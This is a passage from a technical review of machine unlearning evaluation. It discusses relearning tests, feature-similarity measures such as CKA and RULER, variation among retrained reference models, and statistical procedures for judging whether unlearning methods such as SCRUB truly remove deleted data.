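Siddiqui and colleagues tested models unlearned with SCRUB, random relabelling or Circuit Breakers, which pushes the model's features for deleted examples away from their original values. Accuracy on the deleted examples was close to that of a model retrained without them. The researchers then trained the models for ten more epochs on the retained set alone. Accuracy on the deleted examples rose to nearly 100% in the unlearned models, but was just under 50% in the retrained model after the same training.

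This is strong evidence of incomplete forgetting. The extra training included none of the deleted pictures, and the retrained model had already learned from the same retained ones. If the unlearned models were only learning from other aeroplanes, their accuracy should have stayed near 50%, like the retrained model's. The correct answers above that level must come from information that unlearning left in the weights. A simple membership attack did not detect this information. It was right 51.6% of the time on SCRUB's model and 52.2% on the retrained one.

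When the researchers replaced the retained pictures with test pictures, accuracy on the forgotten pictures recovered less. Pictures from the original training may therefore be especially good at undoing the changes from unlearning.

They found similar patterns with the larger ResNet-34, with apples from CIFAR-100, and with 500 atypical pictures from all CIFAR-10 classes. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, SCRUB's forget accuracy rose from 85.7% to 93.4%, while the retrained model's fell from 67.5% to 63.5%. But SCRUB was already 18 points above retraining before the test, so forget accuracy alone was enough to detect the problem on this dataset.

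The test needs examples that a retrained model often gets wrong. The retrained model classified typical or randomly chosen aeroplanes almost perfectly, so there was no lost accuracy to recover. There was more to recover on FairFace, where a model retrained after deleting 90% of African Americans aged 20 to 29 misclassified 61.5% of the deleted faces. The CIFAR-10 results also make it more plausible that SCRUB's final epochs on retained faces undid some of its forgetting.

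### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that accuracy returns easily when unlearning has barely moved the weights. They measured the distance $\|\theta_u-\theta_o\|_2$ between the weights of the unlearned and original models. It was small for SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and random relabelling. It was larger for L1-sparse and for fine-tuning with weight decay, which both resisted relearning better.

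They also tested models on the straight line between the two sets of weights:

$$\theta(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_o+\lambda\,\theta_u,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1 .$$

Accuracy did not drop sharply along the line between the weights of the original model and those of the model unlearned with SCRUB, so further training can return to the original solution without passing through low-accuracy models. Accuracy did collapse partway between the original and retrained models.

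If the explanation is right, moving the weights further from their original values should make forgotten examples harder to recover. Siddiqui and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to every weight and then fine-tuning on the retained set. The next table compares this method with weight decay on the atypical aeroplanes. "After" means after ten further epochs of training on the retained set.

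| Method | Epochs of unlearning | Forget accuracy before | Forget accuracy after | Test accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 30 | 77.8 | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| Weight decay | 50 | 60.0 | 82.2 | 93.1 |
| Weight decay | 100 | 41.8 | 66.1 | 92.8 |
| Noise | 1 | 43.5 | 61.1 | 90.1 |
| Noise | 100 | 45.8 | 58.6 | 89.6 |

After one epoch, the noise method resisted relearning better than weight decay did after 100, but it lost some test accuracy. Neither method resisted relearning as well as the retrained model, whose forget accuracy stayed just under 50%. After 100 epochs of weight decay, forget accuracy was slightly below the retrained model's, but the further training raised it by 24 points.

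How far the weights move may predict resistance to relearning without causing it. Reordering a network's hidden units moves the weights a long way but leaves every answer unchanged, and the reordered network would relearn just as easily. Noise probably works because it damages what the network has memorised, and fine-tuning then repairs mostly what can be learned from the retained pictures.

### Retrained models can also relearn

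If the further training includes some deleted examples, a retrained model can learn from them too. Let $F'$ be the part of the forget set that the experimenter puts back, $H=F\setminus F'$ the part that stays out, and $A'$ the further training. The useful quantity is

$$\text{excess recovery}=\mathrm{Acc}_H\big(A'(\theta_u,R\cup F')\big)-\mathrm{Acc}_H\big(A'(\theta_r,R\cup F')\big).$$

Suppose accuracy on $H$ rises from 50% to 80% in the unlearned model and from 50% to 78% in the retrained one. The unlearned model's gain is then only 2 points larger than the retrained model's. When Siddiqui and colleagues put back 100 atypical aeroplanes, the retrained model also got slightly better at classifying the others. It did not improve when they put back atypical pictures from all classes, presumably because training on an atypical frog does little to help a model classify an atypical lorry.

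Retrained models can recover much more when the forget set is a whole class. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) deleted one class from CIFAR-10 and then trained each model further on only five of the deleted pictures. They counted the epochs until the model recognised at least 90% of new pictures from that class.

| Model | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point |
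|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD weakens the weights that matter most for the forget set, POUR-D changes the model's internal features, and Amnesiac trains on wrong labels. Seven of the ten retrained models reached 90%, even though none had trained on the class before the test. Without that comparison, all three SSD runs would look like clear failures to forget. The evidence against SSD and POUR-D is that they reached 90% sooner than the retrained models and lost less accuracy on the other classes. This evidence is only suggestive, because each method had just three runs.

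SCRUB was the fastest, but its result means little because its model behaved almost exactly like one that gives the same answer for every picture. Such a model would have 100% accuracy on that class and 0% on the others.

Tests of image generators need the same control. *UNO* (2025) trained unlearned generators for 50 more updates on 20 examples of the forgotten class, then measured how much more often they produced that class. It divided each increase by a retrained generator's increase, so retraining scores 1. On CelebA, four unlearning methods scored between 1.33 and 1.53. If the retrained generator's share of such pictures rose by 20 percentage points, a score of 1.5 would mean a rise of 30 points, two-thirds of which would be ordinary learning.

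These scores come from a single run, so they do not show how much chance contributed. The results on MNIST differed from those on CelebA, and *UNO* concludes that resistance to relearning depends strongly on the dataset. A generator's output right after unlearning did not reliably predict how easily it would relearn the forgotten class.

A failed relearning test doesn't prove that a model has forgotten. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) found that existing tests with a few deleted pictures mostly failed to restore forget accuracy in image classifiers. It proposes a more direct attack, which averages the model's features over a few pictures of the deleted class and uses the result to rebuild that class's part of the final layer. This could work if unlearning left the deleted pictures close together in the model's features and only stopped the final layer from classifying them correctly.

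### Measuring similarity between features

The usual measure for comparing features is *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA. An evaluator passes the same $n$ images through two models and records the features just before the final layer. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold these features, with one row per image and the average of each column subtracted. Then $P=XX^\top$ is a table of how similar each pair of images looks to the first model, and $Q=YY^\top$ is the same table for the second. CKA compares the two tables entry by entry:

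$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,Q_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}Q_{ij}^2}} .$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator removes the effect of scale. A score of 1 means the tables are the same apart from scale.

Suppose each model has one feature. For three images, its values are 1, 0 and −1 in the first model and 0, 1 and −1 in the second. The numerator of CKA is 1 and the denominator is $2\times2$, so CKA is 0.25. If the second model's values were −2, 0 and 2, CKA would be 1, because the images would have the same relations to one another. Comparing these relations is useful because separately trained models can store the same information in different features.

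Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, used CKA on a much larger task. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs and removed 100 of the 1,000 classes. One of the best methods was pseudo-labelling, which trains the model to give each deleted photograph the most likely label among the remaining classes. It reduced forget accuracy to 1.0% and kept retained accuracy at 79.5%, compared with 0% and 76.0% for retraining. It took 30 minutes, while retraining took more than three days.

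The features changed much less than the answers. On Office-Home, a separate set of pictures of everyday objects, the similarity between the original model's features and the retrained model's was 89.8%, and pseudo-labelling raised it only to 91.6%. Every method that Kim and colleagues tested left the model's features more similar to the original model's than to the retrained model's. For several methods, changing only the final layer gave much the same result as changing the whole network.

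The original model was already very similar to the retrained one, which made the test rather insensitive. Kim and colleagues think the retrained model had learned similar features from other ImageNet classes. They therefore also deleted the classes most like those in the second dataset, leaving fewer close substitutes. As they raised the number of deleted classes from 100 to 300, the accuracy-based score for pseudo-labelling stayed high, but its features matched the retrained model's less well.

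The retrained model scores 100% on their scale because it is compared with itself. Two separately retrained models would score lower, so it is unclear how far 91.6% falls short of a realistic target.

Yong and colleagues retrained ten models on CIFAR-10 without one class. They resampled these models 10,000 times to estimate how much valid retrained models vary, and flagged an unlearned model if it fell outside the resulting range at least 95% of the time. On the deleted class, the range for CKA between retrained models was 0.78 to 0.84. SCRUB scored 0.52, SSD 0.60 and POUR-D 0.63, although all three had essentially zero accuracy on that class.

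They also compared the direction in which each method moved the average features. For a set $S$, let $\Delta_u^S$ be the average change from the original to the unlearned model, and $\Delta_r^S$ the average change from the original to a retrained one. Their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(\Delta_u^S,\Delta_r^S)=\frac{\Delta_u^S\cdot\Delta_r^S}{\|\Delta_u^S\|\,\|\Delta_r^S\|},$$

which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. SCRUB scored 0.93 on deleted pictures but −0.28 on retained ones. An extra retrained model, which was not among the ten, scored 0.96 and 0.54. Across six such measures, the audit flagged every unlearning method on at least four. It did not flag the extra retrained model on any, though one measure was inconclusive.

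### RULER and very small differences

Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, wanted a measure for individual records. For a record $x$, they compute the cosine similarity $s(x)$ between its features in the unlearned and retrained models. They then compare deleted records with retained ones:

$$M_2=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x\in F}s(x)\;-\;\underset{x\in R}{\mathrm{median}}\;s(x).$$

A value of zero means the two models agree as closely on deleted records as on typical retained ones. A negative value means they agree less on the deleted records, which Cosma and Finke interpret as a residue of the forget set.

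They trained small networks on ten tables of data, such as census and medical records, and deleted a random 1%, 5% or 10%. Four methods, including SCRUB and fine-tuning, passed a simple membership attack on average. $M_2$ was negative in all 12 combinations of method and deletion size, and statistically significant in ten, but the differences were tiny, between −0.0008 and −0.0047.

The result also depends on details unrelated to forgetting. When Cosma and Finke replaced the median with the mean, only three of the 12 results were significant and five became positive. Their main experiments used the whole dataset for every training step. When they trained on small batches, as most engineers do, $M_2$ became positive for three of the four methods. They accept that $M_2$ needs full-batch training, and they do not show a risk that someone could exploit when a classifier reveals only its answers.

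A second measure, $M_4$, can be calculated without a retrained model. It is the rank of each deleted record's similarity to its nearest retained neighbour among the corresponding similarities for retained records. Cosma and Finke expect an average rank of 0.50 after successful unlearning. On a breast cancer dataset the rank was about 0.60, but retrained models had similar ranks, so the excess over 0.50 reflected the data rather than incomplete forgetting.

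They found much higher ranks in a network trained to classify gender from 4,324 photographs of 158 people. When the forget set contained all the photographs of a few people, about 1% of the data, the rank was 0.94 before unlearning. Across the three deletion sizes, it was still between 0.70 and 0.91 after gradient ascent or fine-tuning. These faces have an unusual position in the model's features, but this would show that the model memorised them only if their rank were much lower in a model that never trained on those people.

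### Whether different features contain forgotten information

A difference in features need not be information about the forget set. Take a retrained model with features $h(x)$ and final-layer weights $W$. Multiply some features by ten and divide the matching weights by ten. If $C$ is the diagonal matrix of these multipliers, then

$$(WC^{-1})\,(C\,h(x))=W\,h(x).$$

The model's answers all stay the same, and it has learned nothing about the deleted examples, but CKA can fall sharply because the enlarged features now dominate the similarities between images.

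Unlearning can also change features by damaging them. After Kim and colleagues used gradient ascent on ImageNet, similarity to the retrained model was only 8.3%, but accuracy on the retained data was also low, at 11.4%. In Yong and colleagues' experiments, SCRUB moved the average features of retained pictures 4.6 times as far as retraining did. Those pictures were not meant to be forgotten, so the mismatch is better evidence of a side effect than of memory.

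Unlearned models may also resemble the original because they start from its weights, so they inherit the effects of its random starting point and training order whether or not they remember the deleted data. But random differences between training runs don't fully explain why the original differs from retrained models. On the deleted class, Yong and colleagues found an average CKA of 0.80 between retrained models but only 0.58 between the original and retrained ones. On the other classes, the figures were almost equal, at 0.93 and 0.92. Training on the deleted class had therefore changed how the original model represented that class in particular.

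Yong and colleagues looked for usable information by freezing each model's features and training a new final layer on all ten classes, including the deleted one. The next table compares this linear probe with CKA. All the models except the original had a forget accuracy of essentially zero.

| Model | CKA with retrained models, deleted class | Probe accuracy, deleted class |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.58 | 98.2% |
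| Retrained | 0.80 | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0.52 | 46.0% |
| SSD | 0.60 | 70.2% |
| POUR-D | 0.63 | 70.2% |
| Amnesiac | 0.09 | 74.7% |

The probe recognised 45% of the deleted pictures using the retrained model's features, which were learned from nine other classes, so zero is the wrong target for the probe. SCRUB matched this figure, although CKA rated it even less similar to a retrained model than the original model was. CKA therefore can't measure how much information about the class remains.

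The two tests agree more closely for SSD and POUR-D. The probe's accuracy on the deleted pictures was 25 percentage points higher with their features than with the retrained model's, and both methods recovered faster in the relearning test. Amnesiac also had high probe accuracy but never recovered. Its features may still separate the deleted class, while its training on wrong labels makes the original label hard to relearn from five pictures.

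Yong and colleagues limit their conclusions to the removal of whole classes. Kim and colleagues also warn that CKA may be too insensitive to detect the removal of a single example. Neither audit therefore shows what happens when unlearning removes only some members of a group.

### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test would start with deleted examples that the original model classifies correctly and retrained models often get wrong. The experimenter would compare several unlearned and retrained models, matching their starting weights and data order where possible. All would then train further on the retained set alone, for the same number of steps and with the same settings. A separate, later test could add a few deleted examples.

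To separate memory of particular examples from knowledge of the group, after the further training the experimenter would again subtract accuracy on new examples from accuracy on deleted ones and compare the difference with the retrained model's. The experimenter should also report accuracy on everyone else, to catch a model that gives the same answer to every picture.

Applying the unlearning method to a retrained model is a useful control here too. If that model's forget accuracy rose as much during further training as the ordinary unlearned model's, the method would have made the model easier to train without leaving any trace of the deleted data. The control would also help when comparing features, since a difference that also appears in the control model can't come from earlier training on the forget set.

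The computing time depends on the size of the model. Yong and colleagues retrained ten CIFAR-10 models in just under an hour of computing time. At the speed that Kim and colleagues report for ImageNet, retraining ten models would take about 32 days on the same equipment.

FairFace is small enough for such a test. Suppose that at the 90% share, further training on the retained faces raised SCRUB's forget accuracy from 52.7% to 70%, while its accuracy on new faces from the group stayed near 49% and the retrained model hardly changed. SCRUB would then have kept information about the particular faces it was meant to forget. If accuracy on new faces rose just as much, the gain would more likely come from knowledge of the group, and a comparison with the retrained model that had gone through SCRUB would show whether that knowledge came from the deleted faces.

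## How much retrained models differ from one another

Two models retrained on the same retained set usually differ in forget accuracy. To show that an unlearned model has higher forget accuracy than retraining would give, researchers therefore need to compare it with several retrained models and find an excess larger than the differences among them.

### Where the differences come from

Besides random starting weights and a random data order, training often involves random crops and flips. Even if an engineer fixes all of these, a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and these tiny differences can grow over thousands of steps. In benchmarks, the forget set is often chosen at random too, and each choice has its own retraining target. This last source of variation matters for comparing methods in general, but not for answering one person's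 request, which fixes the forget set.

Papers often report results over several "seeds", the numbers that start a program's random choices, but a seed may control only some of the sources of randomness in training. *Unmerge* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method, reports a test with three seeds, where the seed changes the starting weights but not the data order. When training starts from a fixed pretrained model instead, retraining gives the same result every time, so all three seeds share one retrained model. The standard deviation across seeds then doesn't measure how much retrained models vary.

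*On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) criticises the widespread practice of training one original model and repeating only the unlearning. Suppose an evaluator trains $I$ original models and unlearns each of them $J$ times. Let $\sigma_T$ be the standard deviation due to training and $\sigma_U$ the one due to unlearning. In the simplest case, the variance of the average result is

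$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{I}+\frac{\sigma_U^2}{IJ}.$$

Suppose $\sigma_T$ is 3 points and $\sigma_U$ is 1 point. The average of ten unlearning runs from one original model then has a standard error of 3.0 points, and repeating only the unlearning cannot reduce it below 3 points. If the ten runs are instead split evenly across five original models, the standard error falls to 1.4 points.

Unlearning can also increase the differences between runs. Yu, He and colleagues, who showed that the order of training stages matters, repeated their experiment on one Qwen model with four seeds. The confidence intervals were narrow for the first few unlearning steps and then steadily widened.

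### Five waterbirds

At a deletion share of 10%, the Waterbirds forget set has five pictures. De Min and colleagues report a forget accuracy of 46.7% for plain retraining, with a standard deviation of 24.9 points over three runs. The three retrained models must have classified four, two and one of the five pictures correctly, since no other combination fits both numbers.

Without reweighted sampling, SCRUB's forget accuracy averaged 53.3% and MIU's averaged 60.0%. Over three runs, these are eight and nine correct answers out of 15, compared with seven for retraining. If De Min and colleagues had retrained only once, SCRUB's forget accuracy would have looked 33 points too high if they had got the model with one correct answer, or 27 points too low if they had got the model with four.

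The larger forget sets give steadier results:

| Deletion share | Pictures in forget set | Retrained forget accuracy | Published standard deviation | Corrected for three runs | Expected from number of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 46.7 | 24.9 | 30.6 | 22.3 |
| 50% | 28 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 10.9 | 9.4 |
| 90% | 50 | 41.3 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The published figures describe the spread of the three runs themselves. The corrected ones are about a fifth larger, because three runs tend to understate the spread of all possible runs. The last column is

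$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

the standard deviation for $n$ randomly chosen pictures when a model classifies a fraction $p$ of such pictures correctly. It is close to the corrected figures, so the small number of pictures could explain most of the spread. On new pictures from the same group, of which there are many more, the accuracy of the retrained models at the 10% share had a standard deviation of only 2.9 points.

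On CelebA, where the forget sets are much larger, the standard deviation of the retrained model's forget accuracy was at most 1.0 point at every deletion share. The next table returns to FairFace's African Americans aged 20 to 29, also a fairly large group. It adds to SCRUB's excess forget accuracy over plain retraining a 95% interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations:

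| Deletion share | Excess | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0 | 5 to 9 |
| 50% | 7.6 | −1 to 16 |
| 90% | 14.2 | 3 to 26 |

The intervals treat the runs as independent and are wide because there are only three runs of each kind. Variation between runs is unlikely to explain the whole excess at the 10% and 90% shares. It could do so at 50%, although the other two results make that less likely.

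### The 25-point gap on FairFace

De Min and colleagues report accuracies for FairFace's two minority groups of 56.25% for SCRUB, 38.54% for SalUn and 31.25% for retraining. These figures seem to come from a small test group. If they pool all the test faces over three runs, the group size is almost certainly a multiple of 32, because no other size below about 400 gives all three percentages.

De Min and colleagues do not state the size. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for FairFace* lists 10,954 validation images but gives no counts by age and race together. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) counts 1,209 Middle Eastern faces of all ages in the test data, and probably few of them belong to people over 70. Without the exact size, one can only calculate the error for several plausible sizes.

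For two models with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ faces, a cautious standard error for the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}} .$$

With 32 faces, it is 12.0 points for SCRUB and retraining. The 95% intervals, in percentage points, are:

| Test faces | SCRUB minus retraining (25.0) | SalUn minus retraining (7.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2 to 48 | −16 to 31 |
| 64 | 8 to 42 | −9 to 24 |
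| 128 | 13 to 37 | −4 to 19 |

With 32 faces, SCRUB classified on average eight more of them correctly than the retrained model did, and SalUn between two and three more. After allowing for differences between retrained models, SCRUB still has a lead at all three sizes, though only barely with 32 faces, and SalUn has no lead at any size.

The formula may overstate the error, because both models were tested on the same faces and probably got many of the same ones wrong. Publishing each model's answer for each face would help show how much the models differ. Suppose that in one run SCRUB got eight faces right that the retrained model got wrong, and the retrained model got none right that SCRUB got wrong. Chance would produce such a one-sided result less than 1% of the time. If only SCRUB was right on 12 faces and only the retrained model was right on four, the gap would still be eight, but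 chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

The gap is less certain for two other reasons. First, some training runs may raise or lower the whole group's accuracy, which the formula ignores. On the larger FairFace group at the 90% share, group accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.9 points for SCRUB and 2.1 for retraining. If the minority groups varied as much, the interval for 32 faces would run from about 0 to 50. Second, De Min and colleagues chose SCRUB's result as an example because it stood out, and the most striking of many comparisons tends to exaggerate the true difference.

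The percentages might also be averages of two separate group accuracies, in which case most of the sampling error could come from the smaller group. If one group had 8 faces and the other 128, their equally weighted average would be about as uncertain as a pooled accuracy on 30 faces.

SCRUB probably kept more accuracy on these groups than retraining did, but the true gap could be anywhere from a few points to more than 40.

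### Rebuilding the same reference

In July 2026, Sen Yang and Yuen-Hei Yeung measured this variation in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*. They taught small language models eight made-up facts, four to forget and four to keep, mixed with Wikipedia text. To make the retrained model, they repeated the same training without the four facts to be forgotten. They used five seeds for each of nine models from five families, which gave 45 cases.

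Their training used a low-precision number format, and repeated runs did not give identical results. For one model from each family, they rebuilt the reference three times and measured how much its loss on each forgotten fact shifted. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the fact, in units called nats. The shift that 90% of facts stayed within had a median of 0.93 nats across the families and ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats. Two equally valid references could therefore differ in the probability they give a fact by a factor of 2.5 at the median and about 19 at the top of the range.

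Yang and Yeung then applied their own tests for unlearning to the retrained models. The first version had three requirements. The model's loss on the facts it should keep had to be at most 0.5 nats, its behaviour on other text had to return to within 0.5 nats of the original model's after it relearned the forgotten facts, and it had to pass a check for leftover knowledge. The retrained model met all three in only one case out of 45. Even the original model, which had learned all the facts, met the first requirement in only four cases. Only three of 820 unlearned models passed everything, but most of those failures are little evidence about the unlearning, since the retrained models, which are the correct answer, nearly always failed too.

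Yang and Yeung replaced the fixed limits with ones based on the retrained model's own results and the variation between rebuilds. Under these limits, 38 of the 820 passed, in 15 of the 45 cases. But 29 of the 38 came from the Qwen family, whose references varied most. When Yang and Yeung used the smallest tolerance for every family, only four passed. A noisy reference makes it easier for an unlearned model to pass, so a pass means little unless the evaluator reports the size of the tolerance.

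#### Certifying without a retrained model

One check does not need a retrained model. It compares the unlearned model's loss on the forgotten facts with its loss on similar made-up facts that it never learned. Both losses are measured relative to a base model that learned neither set. The check rejects the model if the forgotten facts are still clearly more likely than the made-up ones by this measure. On wordings reserved for a final test, it rejected the original model in all 45 cases and accepted the retrained one in 44.

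A model can pass this check without having forgotten. Yang and Yeung built a model that kept all its knowledge but lowered the scores of the forbidden answers by a fixed amount. When this check was used alone, the model passed in 28 cases, and in 12 it passed every test based only on outputs. They expect a relearning test to expose it, because the knowledge is still there.

They also prove a limit on choosing an unlearned model without a retrained reference. Suppose an evaluator gets the same measurements in two situations, but the retained data allow a model to work out the deleted fact only in the first. A retrained model would then know the fact only in the first situation, so the correct amount of forgetting differs between the two. An evaluator who makes the same choice in both must be wrong in at least one. The proof covers evaluators who rely on outputs and never-learned facts. It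 doesn't address what someone with access to the weights or the training process could do.

The problem occurred on TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors. The retrained model's loss was about 8 nats on new questions but only about 0.5 to 2 on the deleted answers, because the style of the remaining answers made them easy to guess. The check rejected all 16 unlearned models in every seed, since none could make the deleted answers look as unfamiliar as the new ones. Deleted faces that resemble retained ones cause a similar problem.

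Small samples set another limit. With $m$ forgotten facts and $n$ never-learned ones, a test that ranks them by loss cannot produce a p-value below

$$1\Big/\binom{m+n}{m}.$$

With four unlearned facts and four never-learned facts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70. Yang and Yeung tested up to 20 unlearned models at once and needed a p-value of 1/400, so the check could not have rejected any model, however much it had retained. With 16 never-learned facts, the minimum fell to 1/4845, and the check rejected 498 of the 820 models. The same limit applies to comparisons of training runs. With three unlearned and three retrained models, the p-value cannot fall below 1/20, even if every unlearned model scores higher than every retrained one.

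### Deletions smaller than the noise

*DecisionUnlearn-Bench* (Wu and Lim, 2026) tests language models that sort customers' questions into categories, such as the 77 in a banking dataset. It distinguishes training seeds, which produce the original and retrained models, from adaptation seeds, which control later relearning, and head seeds, which set the starting weights of a new final layer. Repeating the relearning six times from one retrained model shows how much relearning varies, but not how much retrained models differ from one another.

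Wu and Lim also trained one model three times on identical data to see how much its answers changed by chance. Deleting a random 5% of the examples and retraining changed the answers by no more than about twice that amount. They therefore did not compare unlearning methods on this task, because there was too little change for a method to reproduce. The deleted examples may still have had some influence, but this comparison could not measure it reliably.

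For larger deletions they measured *progress* towards retraining,

$$P = 1-\frac{\text{distance from unlearned to retrained model}}{\text{distance from original to retrained model}} .$$

A score of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no better than doing nothing, and a negative score means the method moved the model further away. With one training seed, the SimNPO method passed the test for improvement on 19 of 20 language models. With another seed and the same settings, its score fell from 0.34 to 0.04 on OLMo-3-7B and from 0.28 to −0.18 on Qwen3-4B. The error bars for the first seed did not include this variation between training runs, because they came from resampling the customers' questions for models that had already been trained.

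Retrained models that start from the same pretrained model may all recognise deleted material because of their pretraining, and comparing them with one another will not reveal this. Wu and Lim removed all the examples of some categories from the fine-tuning data, but started every retrained model from the same pretrained language model. In the banking tests, the retrained models correctly classified 21% to 32% of the deleted questions, because they could still use the meanings of the category names. When Wu and Lim replaced the names with meaningless codes and trained again, accuracy on the deleted questions fell to zero. Their retrained models are the right reference for a request to delete fine-tuning data, but not for one that also covers the pretraining data. De Min and colleagues' retrained classifiers also share their ImageNet weights, so the spread between them leaves out any variation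 from pretraining.

### Comparing with several retrained models

These results suggest a practical procedure for a model that is small enough to retrain:

1. Choose the forget set, groups and metrics before looking at any results. To compare methods in general, repeat the procedure with several forget sets.
2. Train about eleven retrained models, each with its own seed, and set one aside as a control. Train several original models as well, and apply the unlearning method to each.
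3. For every metric and group, use the other ten retrained models to calculate the range in which a new retrained model should fall.
4. Check the control, the original models and the unlearned models against these ranges.
5. Publish the number of examples in each group and, where privacy allows, every model's answer to each one.

If the results are roughly normally distributed, the range for one new model is

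$$\bar m \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac1n},$$

where $\bar m$ and $s$ are the mean and corrected standard deviation of the $n$ retrained models, and $t$ is 4.30 for three models and 2.26 for ten at the 95% level. The next table applies this to African Americans aged 20 to 29 at the 90% share. The range for ten models assumes that they would have the same mean and spread as the three that De Min and colleagues trained.

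| Metric | Retrained mean | Range from three models | Range from ten models | SCRUB mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy | 38.5 | 28 to 49 | 33 to 44 | 52.7 |
| Group accuracy | 37.1 | 24 to 50 | 31 to 43 | 48.7 |

With three retrained models for comparison, a model with SCRUB's average group accuracy could still be mistaken for a retrained one, but with ten, both of SCRUB's averages would clearly be too high for a retrained model.

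Each group needs its own range of acceptable accuracy. In this experiment, the standard deviation of the retrained models' accuracy was 0.4 points on all test faces but 2.1 points on new faces from the depleted group. Applying a tolerance based on the whole test set to that group would reject many genuine retrained models.

The control shows whether the procedure flags retrained models by mistake, as does the extra model in the audit of features by Yong and colleagues. With six metrics and three groups there are 18 ranges, so even a valid retrained model will fall outside about one of them by chance. Using each of the eleven models in turn as the control gives a better estimate of how often this happens. If the original models also fall inside the range for a metric, the evaluator should not rely on that metric.

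Retraining more models cannot make up for having too few test faces. By the cautious formula above, an evaluator would need about 180 new faces from the minority groups to measure a gap like SCRUB's 25 points to within 10 points either way. If FairFace's test data contain fewer, the evaluator would have to hold back some training faces before training the original model.
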